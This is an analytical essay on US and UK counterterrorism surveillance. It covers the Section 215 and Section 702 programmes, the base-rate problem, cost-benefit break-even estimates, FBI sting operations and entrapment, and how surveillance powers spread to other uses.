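Supporters of the programme also argued that it could have prevented the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but did not know he was in San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board replied that the NSA had the safe house's number and, without the programme, could have got the telephone companies to look up American calls to it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI.

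The Board concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" and had not made a concrete difference to any investigation of a threat to the United States. The records were often accurate and relevant, but in nearly every case they repeated what the FBI had already learned by asking companies for a particular suspect's records. The Board accepted that intelligence is cumulative and that a tool can be worth having even if it never supplies the decisive clue. But it held that a programme covering almost everyone needs more than some value to justify it, and must be compared with less intrusive ways of getting the same result.

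Some officials likened the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, also opposed closing it, partly because they thought the majority had measured its usefulness too narrowly. The burglar-alarm argument is hard to refute with past results, because the attack the programme would detect may not have happened yet. But the programme could have given warning of some earlier attempts, and the Board pointed out that it gave none before the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. The argument also applies to surveillance of any kind or size, so it is a poor way to choose between programmes.

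### The smaller programme of 2015 to 2019

The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215. From that November, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval for each seed before it could receive the records within two hops of it.

The new programme was much narrower than the old one but still large. According to official figures, in 2018 the NSA had 11 targets and received about 434 million records, including duplicates, covering about 19 million telephone numbers. That June it announced that it was deleting every record it had received since 2015, because some companies had sent data it had no right to hold and it could not separate that data from the rest.

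The Oversight Board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about 100 million dollars over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of the reports, or about one for every 50 million dollars spent, gave the FBI information it did not already have. After receiving one of them, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

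The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, citing its cost, its limited value and problems with the data. In August 2019 the administration still asked Congress to make the authority permanent, because it might be useful again. Congress let it lapse in March 2020. This is unusually clear evidence of how entrenchment works, because the government tried to keep a power that the agency had already decided was not worth using.

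### How Section 702 collects messages

Surveillance under Section 702 starts with a chosen foreigner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence may jointly authorise, for up to a year at a time, the targeting of non-Americans they reasonably believe to be abroad. The purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence, which covers much more than terrorism.

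The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for collecting, keeping and searching it, but not individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists four approved categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drugs trade.

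An NSA analyst chooses an email address, phone number or similar identifier and records why its user appears to be a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, receive or communicate intelligence in an approved category. The Justice Department reviews each decision afterwards. The target need not be suspected of wrongdoing, so a foreign official or a businessman who knows something useful can qualify.

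The government then serves a directive on a company that carries or stores the messages. The company must hand over the target's communications and keep the directive secret, though it can challenge it before the court. Most of the material comes from email and other internet companies, and a smaller part comes from the operators of the main internet cables. In 2011 the court put the total at more than 250 million internet communications a year. In April 2024 Congress allowed the government to also compel other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

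Americans write to foreigners, so some of their messages are collected too. Officials call this incidental collection because the American is not the target, but they know it will happen. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the American may have an ordinary business or personal connection with someone who is not suspected of anything. Nobody knows how often incidental collection happens, and in 2017 the director of national intelligence told Congress that a reliable count was not feasible.

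The reports the NSA distributes give a partial indication. In 2025, according to ODNI, it distributed 4,043 Section 702 reports that referred to at least one American person, company or organisation. The NSA normally hides the names, but other agencies can ask for them, and it revealed 24,487 identities this way that year. ODNI attributes the large increase over 2024 to a single report about foreign attempts to break into American infrastructure, so the figure does not mean that 24,487 Americans came under suspicion.

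### Searching the stored messages

The agencies keep what they collect and can search it later, including for a named American. They need no warrant for such a search, although they would need a court order to intercept that person's messages directly. For most agencies, the search must be reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence. Since 2024 the same rule has applied to the FBI, with narrow exceptions such as searches for evidence that prosecutors must disclose to a defendant.

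| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms about Americans: FBI (years to 30 November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

ODNI reports that the number of targets rose by 20 per cent in 2025, and it has risen every year since publication began except 2020. This count may overstate the number of people targeted, because the agencies count two addresses as two targets until they learn that one person uses both. ODNI also reports that the FBI receives the messages of only about 3 per cent of targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations.

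The reported number of FBI searches has fallen sharply, but the figures are hard to compare over time. According to a Just Security article that argues for a warrant requirement, the FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021. The total for 2022 fell to around 200,000 after the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data. The FBI then began counting distinct search terms instead of searches, and the total fell again.

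The latest figures are also incomplete. In August 2024 the Justice Department discovered that FBI staff were using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let staff open a chosen person's messages. The FBI had not counted these uses as searches and did not switch the filter off until early 2025. Nobody knows how many searches went uncounted. Another FBI practice inflates the figures. If a batch of 50 search terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as American.

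ODNI estimates that 786 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 were primarily meant to protect the American concerned, such as a possible hacking victim, while 3,934 related to targets or subjects of an FBI investigation. But ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that FBI staff have also made improper searches, including for protesters and politicians.

### The case for Section 702

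In July 2014, six months after its report on the telephone records, the Oversight Board published one on Section 702. It found that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew at least partly on Section 702. Among the government's counterterrorism examples, it identified about 30 cases in which Section 702 had supplied the first information about an unknown terrorist or plot, compared with at most one for the telephone records.

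Zazi's case was among Section 702's successes, because the NSA had used it to intercept his emails to the courier. Another was the hunt for Hajji Iman, then second-in-command of Islamic State. The NSA spent more than two years looking for him, relying mainly on Section 702, before American forces killed him in 2016. According to ABC News, officials also say that Section 702 contributed to the drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri in 2022 and gave them valuable insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure.

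According to the government, 59 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2022 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. This figure shows how much the agencies use the programme, but not how many of those articles changed a decision or could have drawn on another source. The 30 cases are better evidence because outsiders with security clearance examined them, though the public still cannot check most of the details. In 2023 the Board again reviewed the programme and called it valuable, but a majority of its members found much weaker evidence that searches about Americans were valuable, and wanted a court to approve those searches.

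The statute lapsed in June 2026, but a court ruling in March allows collection to continue until March 2027, according to The American Prospect (2026).

### Why the two verdicts differed

The Board compared each programme with what the government could do without it. Without the bulk telephone records, the FBI could still get a suspect's records from the companies, a little more slowly and with less history. Without Section 702, the government would need an individual court order for most of the same interceptions, with evidence that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted 606 targets under such orders in 2025, and nearly 350,000 under Section 702. The courts could not handle that many applications, and a large share of the targets would not meet the standard. Defenders of Section 702 see this gap as proof that nothing could replace it, but the gap also shows how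 much surveillance takes place below the usual standard of suspicion.

The type of data also mattered. Section 702 collects messages, which can reveal a plan, as Zazi's emails did. The telephone programme collected calling records, which can only suggest whom to look at next. Section 702 also gathers the messages of selected people, whereas the telephone programme gathered records about nearly everyone, and analysts chose suspects from them later. ODNI therefore says that Section 702 does not allow bulk collection. That is accurate about how the data are collected, but agencies can search the stored messages for people they never selected, which is the feature of bulk collection that worries critics most.

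The Board mainly weighed the programme's usefulness against the privacy of Americans, but nearly all the people Section 702 targets are foreigners, who have much weaker protection under American law. A verdict would be harder to reach if the Board counted their privacy equally.

### Why false alarms outnumber rare threats

Searching a whole population for a few dangerous people runs into a problem of arithmetic known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that an agency screens *N* people, of whom a proportion *p* are real threats. Its test correctly flags a proportion *s* of the real threats, and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of everyone else. The number of real threats flagged is then *N* × *p* × *s*, and the number of innocent people flagged is *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*. Dividing the real threats by the total cancels out *N*:

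share of flagged people who are real threats = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a population of 300 million includes 3,000 terrorist plotters (*p* = 0.00001), a test that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 2,970 plotters and 2,999,970 other people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a plotter. No known method of predicting terrorism is nearly as accurate as this hypothetical test.

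Catching more of the plotters would barely raise the share of flagged people who are plotters. Even a test that caught all of them would leave that share at about 0.1 per cent, because the innocent population is so large that a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred flags far more innocent people than plotters. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, that rate would have to fall to about one in a hundred thousand.

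An agency could treat a flag as a first step and use a further test to remove most of the mistakes, but that would mean investigating three million people, nearly all of them innocent. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 9 per cent of those flagged twice would be plotters, and a third such test would raise the share to about 91 per cent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because someone who looks suspicious in one set of records, perhaps through family abroad or an unusual job, will often look suspicious in the next.

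The calculation applies most directly to systems that scan everyone's data for suspicious patterns. French intelligence services, for example, may run algorithms over communications data to detect terrorist threats, a power that the law of July 2021 made permanent. The calculation does not apply in the same way to the Section 215 programme. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA said it never searched the telephone records for patterns and always began with a specific number.

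The problem came back as analysts moved away from that number. If ten of the 421,875 telephones at the third hop belonged to plotters, a generous assumption for most seeds, the same 99 per cent test would flag all or nearly all of the ten along with about 4,200 other people. The programme's results are consistent with this. Between May 2006 and May 2009 the NSA sent other agencies about 2,900 telephone numbers as leads, but the Board could find only one case in seven years in which the programme had arguably identified a previously unknown suspect.

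Section 702 mostly avoids the problem because an analyst needs a reason to choose each target. If one in ten of the people under consideration had the intelligence an analyst wanted, the same test would be right about 92 per cent of the time when it flagged someone. The real rate is not public, and a useful source of intelligence is not necessarily a threat to anyone. The advantage disappears if an agency scans the stored messages for patterns instead of looking for particular people, since most of the people who wrote them, Americans included, were never targets.

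## What agencies and contractors gain from a lasting threat

Somebody has to check each false alarm, so a programme that produces thousands of them also creates work for analysts, investigators and the companies that supply them. Critics of open-ended counterterrorism argue that this is one of several ways a lasting threat rewards the people who manage it. They claim that budgets and jobs depend on the threat, that officials take the blame for a missed attack but not for an unnecessary power, that no result can show a programme is useless, and that investigators can produce cases themselves through sting operations, in which they help a suspect plan a crime and then arrest him. None of these claims assumes bad faith, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

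### Budgets and jobs

The best-known attempt to measure the American security apparatus is The Washington Post's *Top Secret America* (2010), a series by Dana Priest and William Arkin. Over two years they built a database from public documents such as contracts, job descriptions and property records, and the investigation also drew on hundreds of interviews. The opening article, *A hidden world, growing beyond control*, counted 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 private companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. It estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances. Almost 30 per cent of them worked for contractors, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Washington Post Begins “Top Secret America” Series*.

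The 1,271 organisations are sub-units of only 45 government bodies, so the FBI, for example, is counted many times. The estimate of clearances was too low, since ASIS International's *More Than Four Million Hold U.S. Security Clearances* (2011) reports an official count of 1,419,051 for October 2010. Many of those people worked on weapons or ordinary espionage rather than terrorism. The reporters had no comparable count from before 2001, but they found 33 building complexes for top-secret work in the Washington area that had been built since then or were under construction.

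Their evidence of duplication bears more directly on incentives. Fifty-one federal organisations and military commands were tracking the movement of terrorist money, and analysts published 50,000 intelligence reports a year, many of which nobody read. One would expect this if agencies were competing for money, but Dennis Blair, in an interview before he resigned as director of national intelligence in May 2010, said that much of the apparent overlap was intelligence tailored to different customers. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told The Washington Post that the spending was unsustainable and that he was planning for less. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, asked whether the country had built more capability than it needed. The series shows that many jobs and contracts depended on the work, but it does not show that this dependence kept the work going.

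### The fusion center review

Fusion centers are offices where state and local police pool their reports with federal intelligence agencies. States set them up after 2001 with help from federal grants, and their stated purpose was largely to detect terrorism. In October 2012, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a review of what the federal government had gained from its spending on the centers.

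Senate subcommittee staff read 610 intelligence reports that fusion centers had drafted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, 94 had some connection to possible terrorist activity, and more than a quarter of those appeared to duplicate information the FBI was already sharing faster. The staff found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt a plot. One center had written up a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centers, and government estimates ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

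A former department official named Riegle told the review's investigators that access to local information was not really a principal reason for Washington to back the centers. He had presented it as a benefit anyway because it was "a selling point to the Feds" (quoted in emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer*, 2012).

The department called the review outdated and inaccurate, and said that it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. According to Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, the full Senate committee also denounced its own subcommittee's report and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The objection has some merit, since the staff had examined only one of the centers' products over about a year. However, the centers had received federal money for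 a different reason than helping with ordinary policing. They survived the review, and their defenders now relied partly on the newer justification.

### Blame for a missed attack

The journalist James Fallows argued that in counterterrorism "the political incentives here work only one way". *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) sets out his reasoning. If a politician supports a new measure and no attack follows, the measure seems to have worked. If an attack does follow, the country seems to need more such measures. A politician who wants fewer measures can never be proved right and will be blamed for any later attack.

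Suppose an official thinks that ending a power to watch or search people would add a small probability *p* of an attack, for which he would suffer blame *B*, while keeping it would place a burden *c* on him personally. He will keep the power whenever *p* × *B* is greater than *c*. Since other people bear nearly all the burden, *c* is close to zero, and a tiny *p* is enough. Even an entirely public-spirited official may fail to count harms that nobody reports to him.

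It is less clear whether voters punish restraint. Mueller and Stewart list leaders who responded mildly to terrorism and suffered no visible political damage. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan eventually withdrew the troops and won re-election in 1984. Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much on homeland security as the United States in proportion to their size, and their politicians did not seem to suffer for it.

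But these cases are hand-picked, several concern military retaliation, and none shows what happens to a minister who ends a surveillance power shortly before an attack. Officials can also act on a fear of blame even if it is exaggerated. When British ministers let the 28-day detention limit lapse in 2011, they kept draft legislation ready to restore it, as one would expect if they feared being blamed for a later attack.

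The same behaviour has two other possible explanations. Officials may have been sincerely afraid. Soon after September 2001, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, and Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that he and every other security expert had expected dozens of attacks over many years. Anyone who believed that would have wanted wide powers regardless of the effect on their career. Or the public may have demanded protection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when people feel strong emotion about a bad outcome, they pay little attention to how unlikely it is and want the government to act.

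Public demand cannot be the whole explanation, because officials helped to create it. In 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, said that al-Qaeda intended to strike within months and that its preparations were 90 per cent complete, but no such attack came. But a frightened official would have issued the same warning as a self-interested one, so it is little help in judging which motive was at work.

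The end of the telephone-records programme is more helpful evidence of motive. The NSA gave up the programme before the administration asked Congress to keep the legal authority for it, which an agency trying to protect its budget would not have done. Reluctance to give up a power that might be useful one day explains the request better than money does.

### Success that nobody can disprove

A year without an attack is weak evidence that a security programme works. Suppose that without the programme a large attack would happen on average once in 20 years. The chance of a quiet year would be about 95 per cent if the programme were useless and 100 per cent if it were perfect. Even ten consecutive quiet years would be only about 1.7 times as likely with a perfect programme as with a useless one, so neither critics nor supporters should change their minds much. An agency searching for copies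 of a rogue AI would face the same difficulty.

An attack shows that the existing measures failed at least once, but governments often treat it as proof that they need more measures, as the French parliament did after the killings in Nice.

Officials have also treated a lack of evidence as a reason for concern. In 2005 the FBI and other agencies reported that they had been unable to find a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the United States. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, said, "I remain very concerned about what we are not seeing". In 2010 the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, joined in a warning that a large organised attack had become less likely but that the danger from small ones had raised the overall threat to its highest level since 2001. John Mueller and Mark Stewart quote both remarks as examples of officials inflating the threat. But the hijackers of 2001 had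 lived in the country without the FBI finding them, so its director had good reason to doubt that finding no cells meant the country was safe.

Agencies can partly solve this problem by estimating how much each measure reduces risk. After an extensive search of Department of Homeland Security documents, Mueller and Stewart found only one published reference to such a numerical estimate. Congress's audit office told the department that it was important to compare the costs and benefits of full-body airport scanners, which would cost $1.2 billion a year, but Mueller and Stewart could find no sign that it ever did. The department agreed that a similar study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States would help Congress, but declined to do one because of the burden on its resources. In 2010, after nearly two years of work, a committee of the National Research Council, which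 advises the government on science, concluded that most of the department's risk analyses warranted only low confidence.

A department might behave this way because it wants to avoid awkward answers, or because it is new and disorganised. Either way, legislators have to vote on money and powers without knowing what the existing ones have achieved.

### The break-even test

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies risk, proposed a way to judge the spending without knowing how many attacks it had stopped. The benefit of a security measure is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, multiplied by the loss from each one and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the number of attacks at which the measure pays for itself:

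attacks a year that must be prevented = added spending / (loss per attack × risk reduction)

They put the added spending at 75 billion dollars a year, the amount by which annual American spending on domestic security in 2009 exceeded its 2001 level. Federal homeland security accounts for 50 billion of this, intelligence for 15 billion, and state and local governments for 10 billion. They assumed that the measures already in place in 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. They considered this generous to the government. They began with a loss of 100 million dollars, a high figure for a small attack of the kind the Times Square car bomb might have been if it had not failed.

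The result is 75 billion / (100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. If the feared attack would cost 100 billion dollars, the result is 75 billion / (100 billion × 0.45), or about 1.7 attacks a year, one every seven months.

| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small attack | 1,667 a year |
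| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper estimate for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $100 billion | | 1.7 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | One every 14 months |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear explosion at a port | One every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in central New York | One every 30 years |

The figure of 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed each year if neither the old measures nor the new ones existed. If reducing risk means stopping attacks outright, the old measures and the public would stop about 833 of them, the new spending would stop 750, and about 83 would still succeed. Nothing close to that was happening in the United States, so the new spending cannot have paid for itself by stopping small attacks.

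Rare catastrophes are harder to rule out. Someone who believes that terrorists would otherwise set off a nuclear weapon in New York once every 30 years should accept spending the whole 75 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that such a person should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism, since most of the existing budget went on protection against much smaller attacks. Their argument is a good one for bollards and airport screening, but it is weaker for intelligence gathering, which can detect plots of any size.

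The test also treats the 75 billion dollars as a single purchase, so it cannot identify which measures are worth keeping, and the authors accept that some may be good value. The 45 per cent figure is an assumption that nobody has measured. Halving it would double every number of attacks in the table, and even measures that removed all of the risk would break even only if 750 small attacks a year would otherwise occur. The test counts only financial costs. If it also counted lost privacy or wrongful suspicion, the spending would have to prevent even more attacks to break even.

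Mueller and Stewart put an American's risk of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million a year. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022) later put it at one in 4 million, including the 2001 attacks. Risk regulators commonly begin to treat a danger as unacceptable at around one death a year per 100,000 people. Supporters of the spending can object that attacks are rare because the measures work, but to be what keeps terrorism below that level, the measures would have to prevent more than 3,000 American deaths every year. Mueller and Stewart argue that all the plots exposed since 2001 would together have killed far fewer, and that terrorism generally killed far fewer before 2001 as well. Their count leaves out people whom the measures deterred from plotting at all. Nobody knows how many there were, but the number would have to be very large to bring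 the total to 3,000 deaths a year.

### Producing cases through stings

Convictions are one of the few results a counterterrorism agency can show legislators and the public. After September 2001 the FBI made preventing terrorism its first priority, and by 2014 it was spending more than 40 per cent of its operating budget on counterterrorism, according to *Illusion of Justice* (2014), a study by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. New rules also allowed agents to recruit informants in a community without suspecting anyone there of a crime.

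The researchers examined 27 federal prosecutions involving 77 defendants, reading court records and holding more than 215 interviews with defendants, relatives, lawyers, judges and officials. They chose cases to cover different years, regions and kinds of investigation, but state that the sample is not representative. Only seven current or former prosecutors agreed to speak, so the prosecution's side is less fully represented than the defence's. An informant played a central part in 13 of the investigations, at least eight of which were stings.

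Human Rights Watch relies on other people's counts for its overall figures. Informants figured in nearly half of more than 500 federal counterterrorism convictions, and almost 30 per cent of those informant cases were stings in which the informant took an active part in the plot. That wording implies roughly 75 such convictions, or 15 per cent of the total. Using different categories, the journalist Trevor Aaronson identified 158 defendants in FBI stings, 49 of them in plots that an FBI operative had instigated, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*.

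The "Newburgh Four" case shows how much an informant could do to create a plot. Shahed Hussain, an FBI informant, had spent months trying to start conversations about jihad at a mosque in Newburgh, New York. In 2008 he met James Cromitie in its car park. Hussain devised a plan to bomb a synagogue and fire rockets at an air base, and offered Cromitie as much as 250,000 dollars to take part. Cromitie was enthusiastic at first, then avoided him for several weeks. After losing his job at Walmart, Cromitie rang to say he was broke, and Hussain repeated the offer. Cromitie recruited three other men with promises of money, one of whom had a brother who needed a liver transplant.

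All four received 25 years in prison. A judge said the government "came up with the crime, provided the means ...". In 2023 and 2024 a federal judge ordered their early release.

Hosam Smadi's case is harder to judge. The FBI found him on a website promoting terrorism, and undercover agents began writing to him. He told them repeatedly that he did not want to hurt innocent people and wanted to learn more about Islam first. An FBI behavioural analyst who watched a recording of one meeting thought the agent was dominating it and should act more like a facilitator. Months later Smadi drove what he believed was a bomb into a car park under a Dallas office building and dialled the number he thought would set it off. He received a 24-year prison sentence.

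Prosecutors point to that last step. Mark Wells White, who helped prosecute a Texan named Barry Bujol, dismissed criticism of the informant in that case by asking why Bujol had accepted supplies from a self-described al-Qaeda member and then boarded a boat. A person who tries to set off a bomb is plainly dangerous in some circumstances, but the two sides disagree about whether those circumstances would have arisen without the FBI.

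American law addresses this through the defence of entrapment, which applies if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already "predisposed" to commit it. Prosecutors can use a defendant's earlier opinions as evidence of predisposition. Aziz (2023), who built a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims, describes how they have used old social media posts for this. Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, reports that entrapment claims have contributed to a few acquittals, some hung juries and lighter sentences, and that prosecutors have sometimes dropped charges to avoid losing a retrial. These findings correct a 2014 Human Rights Watch statement that the defence had never succeeded in a federal terrorism case.

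*Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015) provides the broadest evidence, examining 580 prosecutions for signs of entrapment. An informant or undercover agent took part in 317 of them, about 55 per cent, and most of the 317 showed such signs. A sign of entrapment, such as an offer of money, does not prove that the defendant would otherwise have obeyed the law. But the study makes it hard to defend either the claim that only 1 per cent of terrorism prosecutions involved real terrorists or the claim that nobody could be entrapped into terrorism.

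These studies show that stings were common and sometimes created the plots they exposed, but they do not show that the FBI ran them to raise its conviction figures. Human Rights Watch thinks the purpose was preventive, to catch people who might one day turn violent. By its count, all but four of the high-profile domestic terrorism plots of the previous decade were FBI stings. The stings therefore affected how large the threat seemed, because much of what the public saw of domestic terrorism came from operations the FBI had helped to plan.

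### When staff and money move elsewhere

The FBI's transfer of staff to immigration work in 2025 suggests that agencies do not simply protect their counterterrorism budgets while the threat remains. The New Republic's *Trump’s FBI Reassigned a Quarter of Entire Agency onto Immigration*, citing The Intercept, reports that 279 FBI agents worked on immigration cases before that January and more than 6,500 did by September. Including other staff, 9,161 people worked on immigration during those nine months, nearly a quarter of the bureau. Data that Senator Mark Warner obtained gave a lower figure for agents, nearly a quarter of about 13,000, with more than 40 per cent in some large offices, according to Latin Times' *Senate Democrats Say Bondi, Patel Redirected 9,000 FBI Workers*.

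Many of the agents had been working on counterterrorism and cyber threats. In June 2025, after American forces struck Iran, the FBI planned to move a couple of thousand back, according to ABC News' *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism*. Many agents were still on immigration work in September, so the return was at best partial.

Besides the transfers, many offices in the Justice Department's National Security Division had lost at least half their staff to dismissals and resignations by March 2026, according to people who spoke to Rabinowitz (2026) in *Kash Patel gutted FBI counterintelligence team tasked with tracking Iranian threats*. The FBI's director had also dismissed a dozen people from a unit that monitored Iran because they had taken part in an investigation of President Trump. The dismissals came days before the United States went to war with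 Iran. In October 2026, NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) reported that the squads that pursue foreign spies had only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled in many field offices. The FBI called the report of shortages false. Counterintelligence is separate from counterterrorism, but the same simple theory would predict that the bureau protects both.

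The theory therefore needs changing, because agencies do not control their own priorities. A president can reassign their staff, even in wartime. The FBI did not shrink in proportion to the counterterrorism work it gave up, because most of the agents moved to a threat that mattered more to the White House. The administration defends the change by counting immigration enforcement and gang arrests as part of national security. An agency that can move its staff between threats needs some threat to justify its size, but it does not need any particular one to last.

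The legal powers remained when the staff were reassigned. In 2025, while the FBI was moving agents away from counterterrorism, the number of foreigners under Section 702 surveillance rose by 20 per cent, though the NSA does most of that work and much of it is unrelated to terrorism. Earlier, in Northern Ireland, the British army had more than 20,000 soldiers at the height of the conflict. It ended its operation in 2007, keeping a peacetime garrison of no more than 5,000, but the Terrorism Act 2000 remained in force. Soldiers and agents cost money every year, so a government has a reason to withdraw them when it wants to use them elsewhere, but an unused power costs the treasury almost nothing to keep.

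## How counterterrorism powers spread to other uses

A counterterrorism power that is easy to keep can also be used for other purposes. This function creep happens in three main ways. Officials can apply an existing law to a new kind of case, search data they already hold for a new reason, or extend the legal label of terrorist to new groups. There are documented cases of each in the United States and Britain, though in some of them the legislature had allowed the disputed use from the start.

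### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

American police who search a home with a warrant must normally leave a copy of it and a receipt for anything they take. Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets federal agents search in secret and tell the occupant later, usually within 30 days. To allow the delay, a judge must find reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice may endanger someone, let a suspect flee, lead to the destruction of evidence, expose witnesses to intimidation or otherwise "seriously jeopardize" the investigation. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) describes how agents sometimes seize evidence and stage a burglary so that the suspect blames a rival gang.

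In 2001 the Justice Department told Congress that it needed this search power to prevent terrorism, and that courts already allowed such searches. But the text covered every federal crime. Jerrold Nadler, whose district included the World Trade Center site, asked what searches in "all criminal investigations" had to do with terrorism. In 2000, legislators had removed a similar provision from a children's health bill, where it had accompanied measures against methamphetamine.

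Witmer-Rich estimates that federal judges issued fewer than 100 sneak-and-peek warrants a year between 2002 and 2005. They issued 5,601 in 2012. From 2006 to 2011, terrorism accounted for at most 1.4 per cent of these warrants in any year, while drugs usually accounted for about three-quarters. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* lists 3,970 requests in 2010, of which 3,034 concerned drugs and 37 concerned terrorism. There were 11,129 requests in 2013, and Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases* lists 51 for terrorism, or about one in 220.

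According to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, judges received 16,987 requests for new delayed-notice warrants in the year to September 2023 and refused 73. Drugs accounted for 72 per cent of the warrants, fraud for 6 per cent and weapons for 5 per cent. The drug share was also 72 per cent in U.S. Courts' figures for 2018 and barely changed in between.

The growth is harder to interpret than the shares because, as Witmer-Rich points out, the totals mix secret entries into homes with secret tracking of phones and cars and secret collection of email. Investigators used to do some of this without a warrant, so part of the increase may reflect more judicial control rather than more secret entries. The totals don't show how often agents secretly enter homes, which Congress had wanted to know.

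Whether this is function creep is also debatable. The text of Section 213 allows agents to use it against drug dealers, as members of Congress pointed out at the time. The government had already wanted the power for ordinary crime, and the attacks of 11 September led Congress to pass it. Congress also exempted the section from the sunset clause that covered other parts of the Act. In 2003, Senator Russell Feingold tried and failed to add an expiry date. He later won a requirement to publish yearly figures, which are the only reason the public knows how small the terrorism share is.

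### Council surveillance in Britain

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, much of which had previously lacked a clear legal basis. The Act allowed surveillance to prevent crime or disorder and to protect public health, though newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law and ministers defended it partly on that ground. It covered local councils as well as the police and intelligence services. A council official could authorise colleagues to follow and photograph residents without a judge's approval.

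In early 2008 Poole Borough Council, in southern England, watched a couple and their three children for nearly three weeks because it suspected the parents of lying about where they lived to get a child into a popular school. The parents had told the truth, and in 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the operation unlawful because it was neither necessary nor for a proper purpose under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

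A 2010 report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch used freedom-of-information requests to count 8,575 surveillance operations by 372 councils over two years. Some concerned dog fouling and littering, but the total does not measure misuse, because others concerned benefit fraud and rogue traders, which can do serious harm. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval for this kind of surveillance, and can generally use it only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for sales of alcohol and tobacco to children.

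### Improper searches of stored messages

The FBI receives some of the messages collected under Section 702, including messages between Americans and foreign targets, and needs only a new search term to put them to a new use. Until 2024, a search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. According to ABC News, searches that broke the rules included ones about the 2020 racial-justice protests, the January 2021 Capitol riot, and state and federal political figures.

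The details come largely from an opinion that a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court judge wrote in April 2022 and the government released, heavily redacted, in May 2023. In June 2020 the FBI searched for more than 130 people whom police had arrested during protests over the killing of George Floyd. Staff also searched for Capitol riot suspects to look for foreign influence, though they had no specific sign of it. An analyst ran the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because the analyst believed a foreign power was trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of those search terms had enough connection to foreign activity to justify the search.

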